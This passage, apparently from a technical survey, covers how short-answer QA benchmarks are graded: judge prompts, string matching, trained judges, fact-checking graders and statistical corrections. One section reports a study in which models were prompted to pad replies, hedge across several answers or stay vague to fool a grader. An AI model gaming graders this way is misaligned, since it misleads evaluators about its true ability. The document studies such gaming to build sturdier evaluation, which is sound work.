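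Matching the gold answer in meaning is equivalent to being correct if every correct answer is a rewording of the gold answer. The two differ when the benchmark stores only some of the right answers, or a wrong one. A reference-based judge that follows its instructions then makes the same mistakes as a string grader. For some tasks, checking an answer directly is easier than matching it. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, a program can look for a loop without comparing the drawing to the stored one.

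### What goes into a judge prompt

SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, has a well-known judge prompt, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, print in full. It has five parts:

```
state the task and name the three grades
show example responses for each grade, with reasons
give rulings on awkward cases
insert the question, the gold answer and the response
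ask for a single letter: A, B or C
```

The example responses all answer a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The rulings cover many of the answer variants that a string grader would need alias lists to accept. Under one ruling, the judge forgives typos in a person's name. Under another, a response may leave out whatever the question makes obvious, so "San Francisco" matches "San Francisco, California" if the question asks for a city. Each ruling applies to every question in the benchmark, while a string grader would need a new alias for each variant.

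The three grades are correct, incorrect and not attempted. The last is for responses such as "I don't know", which a string grader counts as wrong. Separating them can change which model looks better. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and declined to answer 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined 35%. Of the questions each model attempted, however, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o got 38.0%.

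Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two, though they say this wasn't a formal study of the judge's accuracy. In another check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions to test the quality of the benchmark. The judge rejected 56 of those answers, and 15 of the rejections, more than a quarter, were mistakes. The resulting estimate of the benchmark's error rate assumes that the judge made no mistakes among the 944 answers it accepted.

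Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised the judge's prompt in *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's successor to SimpleQA. They had the original judge grade each response ten times at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and read the responses whose grades varied most. Some gave the right answer with extra information, and others gave approximate numbers. In the rest, the model hedged, half-refused or claimed that the information didn't exist, and the judge was inconsistent about whether this counted as an attempt.

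### Hedges, lists and extra detail

The table below applies both prompts to invented responses about Judi Dench's birthplace, with "York" as the gold answer. The grades follow the written rules, but an actual judge might grade differently.

| Response | Containment | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably York, but I'm not certain | correct | correct | correct |
| York, where her father worked as a doctor | correct | correct | correct |
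| York, Leeds or Sheffield | correct | incorrect | not attempted |
| Leeds or York, most likely York | correct | probably incorrect | correct |
| York, the capital of Scotland | correct | unclear | correct |
| Leeds, not York | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| I don't know | incorrect | not attempted | not attempted |

Both prompts allow a model to sound unsure. They differ most in how they treat lists of candidate answers. The original prompt marks them incorrect, much as the TREC-8 assessors did. The revised prompt grades the candidate the model settles on, and counts the response as not attempted if the model never settles on one.

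This change affects the benchmark's headline score. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ not attempted, SimpleQA's F-score is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}.$$

An incorrect answer therefore adds twice as much to the denominator as an unattempted one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 40 correctly, 40 incorrectly and 20 with lists that include the gold answer. Its F-score is 40% under the original prompt and 44% under the revised one, which penalizes lists less but still doesn't count them as correct. Containment credits all 20 lists, so the model scores 60%.

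The revised prompt is clearer than the original about extra detail. Like the judge prompt in *To Call or Not to Call*, it instructs the judge to ignore additions unless they contradict the gold answer. The original prompt forbids incorrect information in hedged answers but has no rule for a confident answer with a false aside.

Some distinctions in the prompts are debatable. When a question asks for the names of both Obama children, both prompts grade "Malia." as incorrect, but they grade it as not attempted if the model adds that it isn't sure about the other child.

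### Numbers

The original prompt requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. Under this rule, 115k and 124k are correct when the gold answer is "120k", but 113k is not. The rule is too strict when the gold answer is a precise figure that sources report slightly differently. For example, the judge rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 because the gold answer was 8,282.

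Haas and colleagues instead wrote an acceptable range into each numerical gold answer. Counts of up to about 50 must be exact, medium-sized quantities get a margin of roughly 1%, and very large ones roughly 5%. The change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the 1,073 questions then in the set. But some ranges are hard to defend. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the revised prompt accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

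Numeric rules like those of Hassan and colleagues could apply the same ranges without a language model.

### Smaller trained judges

Some judges are much smaller than chat models. Bulian, Buck and colleagues introduced one called BEM in *Tomayto, Tomahto* (2022). They trained BERT, an early language model, on people's decisions about whether answers to SQuAD questions were equivalent to the gold answers. BEM takes the question, the gold answer and the candidate answer, and outputs a score for how likely the two answers are to be equivalent. The evaluator chooses the passing score.

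PEDANTS, a 2024 classifier from the group behind *CFMatch*, is even smaller. Its training examples follow the rules that human officials use to decide disputed answers in trivia contests. The classifier takes the same three inputs as BEM, turns them into features such as the words they contain and how much the two answers overlap, and uses these features to score whether the candidate is correct.

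Both classifiers take little compute to run, and anyone can keep a copy that will give the same scores years later. But their knowledge is limited. A classifier that relies heavily on shared words has little basis for comparing "Jicheng" with "Peking". Both were also trained on short answers, so the answer may first need to be extracted from a long chat response.

### How much the gold answer helps

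Chandak and colleagues compared judging with and without a gold answer. They collected Qwen2.5-7B's responses to the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. A rule-based program can check these answers, so they treated its marks as correct. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, then graded the responses both ways. Its agreement with the program was 0.98 when it had the gold answer and 0.72 when it didn't. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the gold answer.

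These figures are values of Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $P_o$ is the share of responses on which two graders agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of responses that each grader marks correct. The correction matters most when nearly all the responses are right. Two graders who agree on 90% of responses get a $\pi$ of 0.8 if each marks half of them correct, but only 0.44 if each marks 90% correct. In the MATH test, about half the responses were right, so 0.98 corresponds to roughly 99% agreement and 0.72 to roughly 86%.

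The MATH result is weak evidence about names and places, because a program could already match the MATH answers. To study questions answered in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge. They removed the options and had four models answer freely. Two of the researchers then independently compared about 800 responses per test with the gold answers, using web search and calculators.

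On both tests, recent judges that saw the gold answer agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges that didn't see the gold answer did worse and too often marked wrong answers correct, a mistake that made up more than 80% of the errors for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

Two features of the design make this a favourable test for reference-based judges. Like the judges, the two human graders marked responses against the gold answers, so the study measures how well a judge recognizes a match, whether or not the gold answer is true. The comparison also included only questions that had a single right answer and that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. This removed most of the ambiguous questions and questions with several answers,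 which caused about a third of the false negatives that Kamalloo and colleagues found under exact match.

### Padding, lists and contradictory endings

Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the judge with vague replies or several answers at once. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, did. They had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from the same two tests under four prompts:

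- The baseline prompt asked for a concise answer of three or four sentences.
- The verbose prompt asked for 10–15 sentences.
- The strategic prompt told the model to consider including several answers if it was unsure, and to keep the reply vague enough to fool a grader.
- The forward prompt showed the model the answer options. It told the model to put the most correct option near the start and the most incorrect one near the end, and to present both as valid.

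Four small judges then compared each reply with the gold answer and marked it 1 or 0. Khatore and colleagues had expected the tricks to raise scores, but they report that the baseline answers scored higher, except when Gemma-2-2B judged the GPQA answers. In their detailed results for the strategic prompt, scores also rose very slightly in two cases with Qwen3-4B as the judge.

Containment would grade many of these replies differently, although the study didn't test it. The forward prompt includes a sample reply about the capital of Spain that names Madrid and then mentions Barcelona. A string grader would accept this reply whether the gold answer were "Madrid" or "Barcelona". Padding can't lower a model's score under containment either.

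The lower scores don't prove that the judges detected every trick, because the manipulated replies often contained less information. In one physics example, the baseline answer gave the wavelengths as one-ninth as long, while the strategic answer described them only as shorter by a factor related to the square of the atomic number. A judge that rejects the second reply may be reacting to the missing answer, and containment would probably reject it too. A stricter test would keep the correct answer word for word and change only the text around it. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so no model could learn which tricks worked.

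When the judges could give any score from 0 to 1, the strategic replies to GPQA questions scored higher than the baseline replies in 13–49% of cases, depending on the judge, the model and the type of question. When the judges could only answer yes or no, at most 9% went from wrong to right. The first figure includes rises as small as 0.1, and neither figure subtracts the replies whose scores fell. Still, partial credit gives a vague reply more ways to raise its score.

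The choice of judge also mattered. Gemma-2-2B sometimes accepted every answer in a subset, which makes it useless as a grader even if it is hard to trick.

### Mistakes that string graders don't make

A language model judge can accept an answer that shares almost no words with the gold answer. For example, one judge accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal, an answer that a containment check rejects.

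In 2024, Thakur and colleagues tested judges with dummy answers to TriviaQA questions. Some judges, notably Llama-2 70B, accepted many replies that were just "Yes" or "Sure". The researchers suggest that an irrelevant reply may lead a judge to grade one of the gold answers instead. Judges made fewer mistakes when the reply merely repeated the question. Many judges also rejected some word-for-word copies of a gold answer, which exact match always accepts.

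The better judges of that period also had trouble with incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo correctly rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were under-specified. One under-specified answer lists the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numerals for the last three. It is arguable whether that answer should fail, which may partly explain the low figure.

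Thakur and colleagues also estimated how lenient each judge was. In their model, a judge reaches the right verdict with probability $P_c$, and otherwise outputs "correct" with probability $P_+$. It therefore accepts a fraction $(1-P_c)P_+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $(1-P_c)(1-P_+)$ of right ones. Their estimates imply that GPT-4 Turbo accepted about 9% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of right ones. For Llama-2 70B, the figures are about 34% and less than 1%.

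The researchers tried four judge prompts, from 45 to 301 tokens long. With longer, more detailed prompts, the best judges improved slightly, but the weaker ones agreed less with people. An evaluator who uses a small judge with a prompt as long as SimpleQA's, which is almost a thousand words, should check that the judge can follow it.

All those judges are obsolete, but newer ones still make errors, and some are too strict. On a 2026 legal benchmark, one judge produced 10.8% false negatives and 0.9% false positives, which lowers scores overall.

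A judge can even reproduce the typical error of containment if its instructions tell it to look for a string. Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, used OpenAI's gpt-6.1-terra to grade answers about a user's past conversations. In five answers to one question, the model being graded reported finding nothing relevant and then offered general advice that happened to include the gold answer. The judge accepted all five, but two people rejected them. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's rubric, which, read literally, rewards any response that includes the answer.

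The next section compares error rates for judges and string graders on the same answers.

### Cost

A judge has to process its whole prompt for every answer. SimpleQA's original prompt has 963 words, so grading one model on all 4,326 questions means processing about 4.2 million words of instructions. For the 481,764 answers that *Beyond Math and Code* graded by substring matching, the total would be about 464 million words. At an assumed 1.3 tokens per word and one dollar per million tokens, this would cost roughly $600. Many laboratories can afford that for a final evaluation, but it is expensive to repeat for each small change to an experiment, and the cost grows quickly if the judge also supplies rewards during training.

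Chandak and colleagues found that evaluating models on free-form answers, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, cost no more in total than evaluating them with multiple choice. The models wrote longer responses when they saw options, and generating responses cost far more than grading them. Using a string match instead of the judge would have saved only the cost of grading, which was a small part of the total.

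*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compares language-model judges with human graders. The best method it tested puts the instructions, the rubric and the scoring scale into a single prompt. In several cases, this method was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders while taking less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human comparison was a small pilot, with three graders on each of two tasks.

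The RAND judges scored essays, biology answers and other open-ended work against rubrics, without a gold answer to match, so their accuracy doesn't carry over to short factual questions. But when Dev and colleagues tried breaking the rubric into smaller criteria and having software optimize the prompt, neither method beat the single prompt. An evaluator who already has a working judge prompt probably shouldn't start by building something more elaborate.

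### Repeat runs and new versions

The same judge can give the same answer different marks on different runs. On a large benchmark, this has little effect on the total. Suppose a judge's verdict is a coin toss for 5% of 1,000 answers and fixed for the rest. The standard deviation of the score from run to run is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{50 \times 0.25}}{1000} \approx 0.35 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Anyone who studies individual answers will notice the variation more, since about 25 of the 1,000 marks would differ between two runs.

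Evaluators usually reduce this variation by setting the temperature to zero, so that the judge picks the most likely output each time. Dev and colleagues did so, and left out reasoning models because many don't allow that setting and because they cost more and respond more slowly. Excluding them is becoming harder to accept, because many of the strongest models now reason before they answer.

Changing the judge is a bigger problem than rerunning it, because a new judge can shift many marks in the same direction. Knight and colleagues first had Qwen3-14B grade its own answers, then regraded them all with gpt-6.1-terra under the same rubrics, with a second model deciding 26 selected cases. Of 872 answers that received a definite grade, 94 changed grade, 84 of them from incorrect to correct. Averaging repeat runs of the first judge would not have revealed this shift. The new judge was probably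 an improvement, since the first had passed four replies that explicitly gave no answer, but the two judges' scores aren't comparable.

Chandak and colleagues recommend that researchers settle on one judge with downloadable weights, so that a provider can't alter or withdraw it. In their tests, swapping one recent judge for another did not significantly change the models' rankings. Evaluators who rely on a hosted judge can keep a fixed set of hand-labelled answers and regrade it whenever the model or the prompt changes. The set should include some of the dummy answers from 2024, such as "Sure" and verbatim copies of the gold answer. Running exact match first, as Inspect's `cascade()` allows, grades the verbatim copies without calling the judge.

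## How often each grader disagrees with people

Researchers measure a grader's errors by having people mark the same answers and counting the disagreements. Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 and released the marked answers as a dataset called EVOUNA. It contains 24,790 answers from the FiD pipeline and four language models to 3,020 Natural Questions items and 1,938 TriviaQA items.

The researchers marked each response themselves against the gold answers. If a response gave a direct answer and then explained it, they marked only the direct answer. One person marked FiD, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-3.5, another marked ChatGPT-4, and a third marked Bing Chat, so some of the differences between systems could come from the markers. A second person also marked 500 answers from each system on each question set, and the agreement between the two markers gives a ceiling for any automatic grader.

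The table shows how often each grader agreed with the first person's mark. The string match is exact match (EM) for FiD and containment for the other four systems.

| Answers from | Questions | String match | GPT-3.5 judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | Natural Questions | 89.7% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 84.8% | 84.1% | 96.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 80.3% | 82.2% | 95.6% |
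| ChatGPT-4 | Natural Questions | 82.5% | 80.9% | 96.6% |
| Bing Chat | Natural Questions | 82.3% | 69.5% | 95.5% |
| FiD | TriviaQA | 91.8% | 95.7% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 92.3% | 91.2% | 99.4% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 92.3% | 92.5% | 98.8% |
| ChatGPT-4 | TriviaQA | 91.1% | 92.4% | 99.8% |
| Bing Chat | TriviaQA | 89.8% | 80.9% | 99.8% |

On the three GPT models, containment and the judge agreed with people at rates within two points of each other. On Bing Chat, containment agreed with people more often than the judge did, by 12.8 points on Natural Questions and 8.9 on TriviaQA. The judge rejected 35% of Bing Chat's right answers to Natural Questions, compared with 20% for containment.

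Answer length was probably part of the reason. The judge's accuracy was 90% on answers of up to 35 tokens, 71% on answers of 36–70 tokens and 40% on longer answers. Bing Chat's answers averaged about 50 tokens and FiD's about 5. Telling the judge to think step by step raised its accuracy on Bing Chat's Natural Questions answers to 80.4%, still below containment's accuracy. Asking instead for a verdict followed by a reason lowered it to 55.6%.

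That judge was text-davinci-003, which is long obsolete, so its defeat says little about current judges.

### Checking the facts instead of the references

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* used EVOUNA again in 2026 but gave the human markers a different instruction. They saw only the question and the response and looked up the facts themselves, so they could mark an answer right even if it contradicted the gold answer.

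The researchers drew 998 answers, each to a different question, in nearly equal numbers from each system, question set and EVOUNA mark. They graded all of them with eight existing graders and their own grader, FactForm. People then labelled 400 of the answers, made up of all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three language-model judges and 233 drawn at random from the rest. Weights correct for the oversampling of disagreements.

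Two people labelled each answer, and a third settled the 44 cases where they differed. They found 272 answers right and 112 wrong, and classed the other 16 as abstentions or impossible to determine.

| Grader | False positives, share of wrong answers | False negatives, share of right answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 1.0% | 82.1% | 41.6% |
| Token F1 | 6.9% | 66.6% | 36.8% |
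| Containment | 5.8% | 28.4% | 17.1% |
| BEM | 39.5% | 15.3% | 27.4% |
| PEDANTS | 31.8% | 16.4% | 24.1% |
| Five-point judge | 7.1% | 16.1% | 11.6% |
| Judge scoring from 0 to 1 | 6.2% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| Binary judge | 2.7% | 19.8% | 11.2% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% | 7.7% |

For the graders that give partial credit, the first column is the average score on wrong answers, and the second is how far right answers fall short of full marks on average.

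Containment removes most of EM's false negatives but adds about five points of false positives. The binary judge makes fewer errors of both kinds than containment, so in this sample accuracy is no reason to prefer containment. FactForm has the lowest average error because it rejects far fewer right answers, though it accepts more wrong ones than either containment or the binary judge.

An earlier pilot in the same paper used newer models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, and told them to give only a concise answer. People judged 115 of the pilot's test answers right and 26 wrong. EM rejected 48 of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. Containment rejected 19 right answers and accepted two wrong ones. With only 26 wrong answers, the 95% interval for containment's false-positive rate runs from about 1% to 25%, so the pilot is much more informative about false negatives.

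EM's false-negative rate was 42% in the pilot and 82% on EVOUNA, and containment's was 17% and 28%. The models, prompts and question sets all differed, so shorter answers can't explain the whole gap, but they must explain much of EM's lower rate in the pilot.

### People disagree with the references too

The earlier estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks wrong are right comes from these labels. About 4% of the answers it marks right are wrong. One question asks for the largest city in Ohio. The references list Cleveland, and the binary judge gave no credit to "Columbus", which is now correct.

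About 22% of the right answers in the sample had been marked wrong in EVOUNA. That share is unusually high because the researchers drew half their sample from answers marked wrong. In the full dataset, people marked about 78% of answers right, and with the same error rates the share would be closer to 8%. The false-negative rates in the table are therefore probably higher than they would be for a random sample of EVOUNA.

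Agreement looks much better when people mark against the reference answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 400 short answers with the references. Across all 400 answers, every pair of graders, human or model, reached a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.93. Like Scott's $\pi$, kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. On HotpotQA, the judge agreed with one of the people more closely (0.97) than the two people agreed with each other (0.85).

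The two results are compatible because the second measures only agreement with the gold answer. A claim that a grader "agrees with humans" means little unless readers know whether those humans saw the gold answer.

The FactForm comparison has several limitations. The answers came from 2023 systems, and the researchers were testing their own grader, although they froze its code and the success criteria before anyone labelled the new answers. The annotators were volunteers the researchers knew. Their kappa was 0.74 overall but only 0.50 on the 167 answers where the graders had disagreed, which matter most for comparing FactForm with the judges.

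FactForm's advantage also depended on the judge model, which was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the main results. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's average error was 7.1% on the 285 labelled answers that every model-based grader scored, compared with 5.0–5.1% for the three ordinary judges. Those differences were within the noise.

### How FactForm grades an answer

FactForm accepts an answer that matches a reference in meaning, and otherwise consults facts from outside the benchmark. The procedure is roughly this, with the first line that applies setting the score:

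```
write a short factual note from Wikipedia, using only the question
no real answer                            -> 0
several candidates, none chosen           -> 0.25
same meaning as a reference               -> 1
note supports the answer                  -> 1
note contradicts the answer               -> 0
note is silent, answer is less precise    -> 0.85
note is silent, answer is partial         -> 0.6
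note is silent, answer is different       -> ask the judge's own knowledge
false claim about the point in question   -> multiply the score by 0.25
```

In the second-to-last step, an answer gets 0.75 if the judge's verdict is correct, 0.5 if it is unsure, and 0 if it is incorrect. The last line applies in addition to the others, even to an answer that matches a reference.

A language model writes the search queries and the note without seeing the response, so a confident wrong answer can't influence the search. All responses to a question share one note. In one further call, the judge makes all the decisions about a response, and a program converts them into a score. A tenth of the final score comes from the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

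"Columbus" gets full marks because the note supports it. Checking against the note can also give a wrong answer a high score. When asked which number on the Beaufort scale is a gale, one system answered 9, but the reference was 8. The note loosely described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9, and FactForm gave the answer 0.98.

With its extra steps and two runs per answer, FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, compared with $0.0008 for an ordinary judge. Adding the Wikipedia note to an existing judge's prompt is cheaper, and it lowered the three judges' average errors by 1.7–1.9 points, about half of FactForm's lead. Neither method is obviously worth the extra cost for a benchmark with complete, current references. On answers that EVOUNA marks right, the binary judge had a lower average error than FactForm, 19.2% against 24.4%.

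### Accept on a string match, otherwise ask a judge

A simpler combination is a cascade like Inspect's, which calls a judge only when the string match fails. Let $f_1$ and $m_1$ be the string match's false-positive and false-negative rates. Let $f_2$ and $m_2$ be the judge's rates on the answers that the string match has already rejected. The cascade's rates are then

$$f = f_1 + (1-f_1)f_2, \qquad m = m_1 m_2.$$

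Putting the judge's overall false-negative rate into the second formula assumes that the two graders miss right answers independently. They don't, because they share a list of references, and both tend to reject a right answer that the list omits. The result is therefore likely to be too low. With the EVOUNA figures, it is $0.284 \times 0.198 = 5.6\%$, which would beat FactForm.

A made-up split shows how much this matters. Suppose the references omit a fifth of the right answers, and each grader rejects 80% of those. To keep the overall rates at 28.4% and 19.8%, containment must reject 15.5% of the remaining right answers and the judge 4.75%. Even if the graders err independently within each group, the cascade misses

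$$0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.155 \times 0.0475 = 13.4\%$$

of right answers, more than twice the naive figure. The two overall rates alone only show that the true figure lies somewhere between 0 and 19.8%. To find it, an evaluator has to test the judge on right answers that the string match rejected.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran this test on mathematical answers, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard. A rule-based checker graded the answers first, and a small model judged only the ones the checker rejected. The best untrained judge accepted 59% of the right answers in that group. These were hard cases, such as pairs of expressions that take several steps of algebra to show equal. In a separate test, a checker combined with a judge accepted about three percentage points more of the right answers than the checker alone, and more than 98% of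 the answers the combination accepted were still right.

Adding more judges doesn't remove the problem, because judges share errors with one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of independent votes is

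$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5. Both studies used tasks more open to dispute than matching a name, so the exact numbers may not apply to factual questions. A string match probably shares fewer errors with a judge than a second judge would, but gaps in the reference answers affect both the string match and the judge.

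The cascade's false positive rate depends on which string match runs first. With containment, the rate is at least 5.8%, twice the binary judge's, because the answers containment accepts never go to the judge. It could be as high as 8.5% if the two graders accept entirely different wrong answers. With EM, the rate stays between 2.7% and 3.7%, but EM saves few calls to the judge. For a model that is right 70% of the time, EM would settle only 13% of EVOUNA-style responses without the judge, while containment would settle 52%.

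### Correcting a score for known errors

An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can correct the total score without fixing any individual mark. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. At the rates in the EVOUNA table, containment accepts 71.6% of the right answers, about 501, and 5.8% of the 300 wrong ones, about 17. The reported accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 0.716 + 0.3 \times 0.058 = 51.9\%.$$

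The correction formula introduced earlier, with $f$ as the false-positive rate and $m$ as the false-negative rate, runs this backwards:

$$t = \frac{0.519 - 0.058}{1 - 0.058 - 0.284} = 70\%.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

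*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below $f/(f+m)$ and too low when it is above. For containment at these rates, the crossover is 17%, so containment would overstate the accuracy of a very weak model and understate that of nearly every other model.

The correction divides by $1-f-m$, so the smaller this value is, the more the correction magnifies errors in the reported score. For containment the value is 0.658, and an error of one point becomes about 1.5 points in the corrected score. For EM on the same answers it is 0.169, and an error of one point becomes about six, so correcting an EM score on long responses is hardly worthwhile.

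In the formula, $f$ is a share of wrong answers and $m$ is a share of right ones, but papers often report both as shares of all answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the legal benchmark mentioned earlier, reports its judge's 0.9% false positives and 10.8% false negatives this way. People marked 72% of the answers right, so $f = 0.9/28 = 3.2\%$ and $m = 10.8/72 = 15\%$. With these rates, the formula corrects the judge's raw score of 62.1% to 72%. With the published shares, it would give 69.3%.

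### How many answers to label

The error rates have to come from answers that people have labelled, and the labels bring uncertainty of their own. If an audit contains $n_w$ wrong answers and $n_r$ right ones, and the benchmark itself is very large, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(t) \approx \frac{(1-t)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_w} + t^2\,\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_r}}{(1-f-m)^2}.$$

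Lee and colleagues also ask whether the correction is worth making, since an evaluator could ignore the grader and report the share of audited answers that people marked right. The table shows roughly how many labels each option needs for a 95% margin of error of five points, assuming a model that is right 70% of the time and the EVOUNA error rates.

| What the evaluator does with the labels | Containment | Binary judge |
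|---|---|---|
| Ignores the grader and reports the share people marked right | 320 | 320 |
| Estimates $f$ and $m$ from a random sample and applies the formula | 560 | 300 |
| Finds the share right among accepted and rejected answers in a random sample | 210 | 160 |
| Does the same, but takes about three-quarters of the sample from rejected answers | 170 | 110 |

The textbook correction is worse than ignoring containment altogether, and it barely helps with the judge. The third method uses the same labels better. In this example, 96.6% of the answers that containment accepts are right, and so are 41.3% of those it rejects. Containment accepts 51.9% of all answers, so the accuracy is

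$$0.519 \times 0.966 + 0.481 \times 0.413 = 70\%.$$

Most of the uncertainty is about the rejected answers, so labelling more of them helps. To cut the margin of error from 5 points to 2.5, an evaluator needs four times as many labels in every row.

When the marks are yes-or-no and the benchmark is large, the third method is nearly equivalent to a method called PPI++. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods tested, provided the labels come from the model under evaluation.

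Human labels also contain mistakes. In EVOUNA, two people gave different marks to 3–5% of the Natural Questions answers, a disagreement rate about as large as containment's false-positive rate. A single annotator's mistakes would therefore make an estimate of $f$ unreliable, so at least two people should label each answer, with a third to settle disagreements. The annotators should also know whether they are checking facts or agreement with the gold answer, because the corrected accuracy will measure whichever one they labelled.

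### Why old error rates don't carry over

Reusing published rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula would save all this labelling, but it works only if $f$ and $m$ stay fixed, and they often don't. The formula does stay valid when the share of right answers changes, unlike the third method. At the same $f$ and $m$, 96.6% of accepted answers are right for a model with 70% accuracy, but only 84% for a model with 30%.

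In EVOUNA, containment rejected 22.9% of GPT-3.5's right answers on Natural Questions but only 9.7% on TriviaQA. GPT-3.5 scored 71.0% on TriviaQA by containment and 78.4% by human marking. Correcting the containment score with the Natural Questions error rates gives 92%, which is further from the human score than the uncorrected 71.0%.

A grader's error rates can also differ between models on the same questions. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but a judge based on Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates widened the false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so no single set of rates could fit both models. The judge was also very poor overall, with a $1-f-m$ of 0.09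 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen, and a better one would have distorted the comparison less.

Sometimes fresh labels aren't available for every group. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made similar points. The researchers estimated the model's error rates from 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, and the paper describes applying the rates to such pairs as plausible but untested.

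An evaluator who must borrow error rates can at least label a few dozen of the new model's answers first. That is enough to detect a large change, such as a doubled false-negative rate, but not a small one. With 50 right answers and a true false-negative rate of 28%, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's estimated error rates with their intervals, and making a weaker claim when those rates differ.

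## Whether string matching changes which model looks better

People often use a benchmark to find out which of several models is best, and for that the scores can be wrong as long as the order is right. If the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, a more accurate model always scores higher, but the gaps between scores shrink. At containment's error rates in the fact-checked EVOUNA sample, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 6.6 points.

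String matching can change which model ranks higher when its error rates differ between models. Suppose a terse model and a wordy one both answer 60% of the questions correctly.

| | Terse model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2% | 10% |
| Score | 42.8% | 52.0% |

The terse model would have to be right 73.5% of the time to get the same score as the wordy one. Containment tends to favour wordy models, while exact match (EM) tends to favour terse ones. Whether string matching ranks models correctly therefore depends on how much the error rates vary among them.

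### The TREC contests

Researchers usually compare two rankings with Kendall's tau. If the rankings agree on the order of $C$ pairs of systems and disagree on $D$ pairs, then for $n$ systems

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is $(1-\tau)/2$.

Breck, Burger and colleagues, in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, tested a method close to containment on 41 sets of responses from the TREC-8 contest. Their program, Qaviar, drops common words and word endings, then accepts a response if it contains a large enough share of the gold answer's remaining words. Its judgments matched those of the contest's assessors on 93–95% of 37,927 responses, depending on the threshold. With the threshold at 25%, it accepted 7,521 responses, while the assessors accepted 5,768.

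Despite such errors, Qaviar's ranking had a tau of 0.920 with the official one, which means it reversed about 33 of the 820 pairs. The official ranking combined the judgements of three assessors per question. Rankings based on a single assessor agreed with it only slightly better, with an average tau of 0.956, or about 18 reversed pairs.

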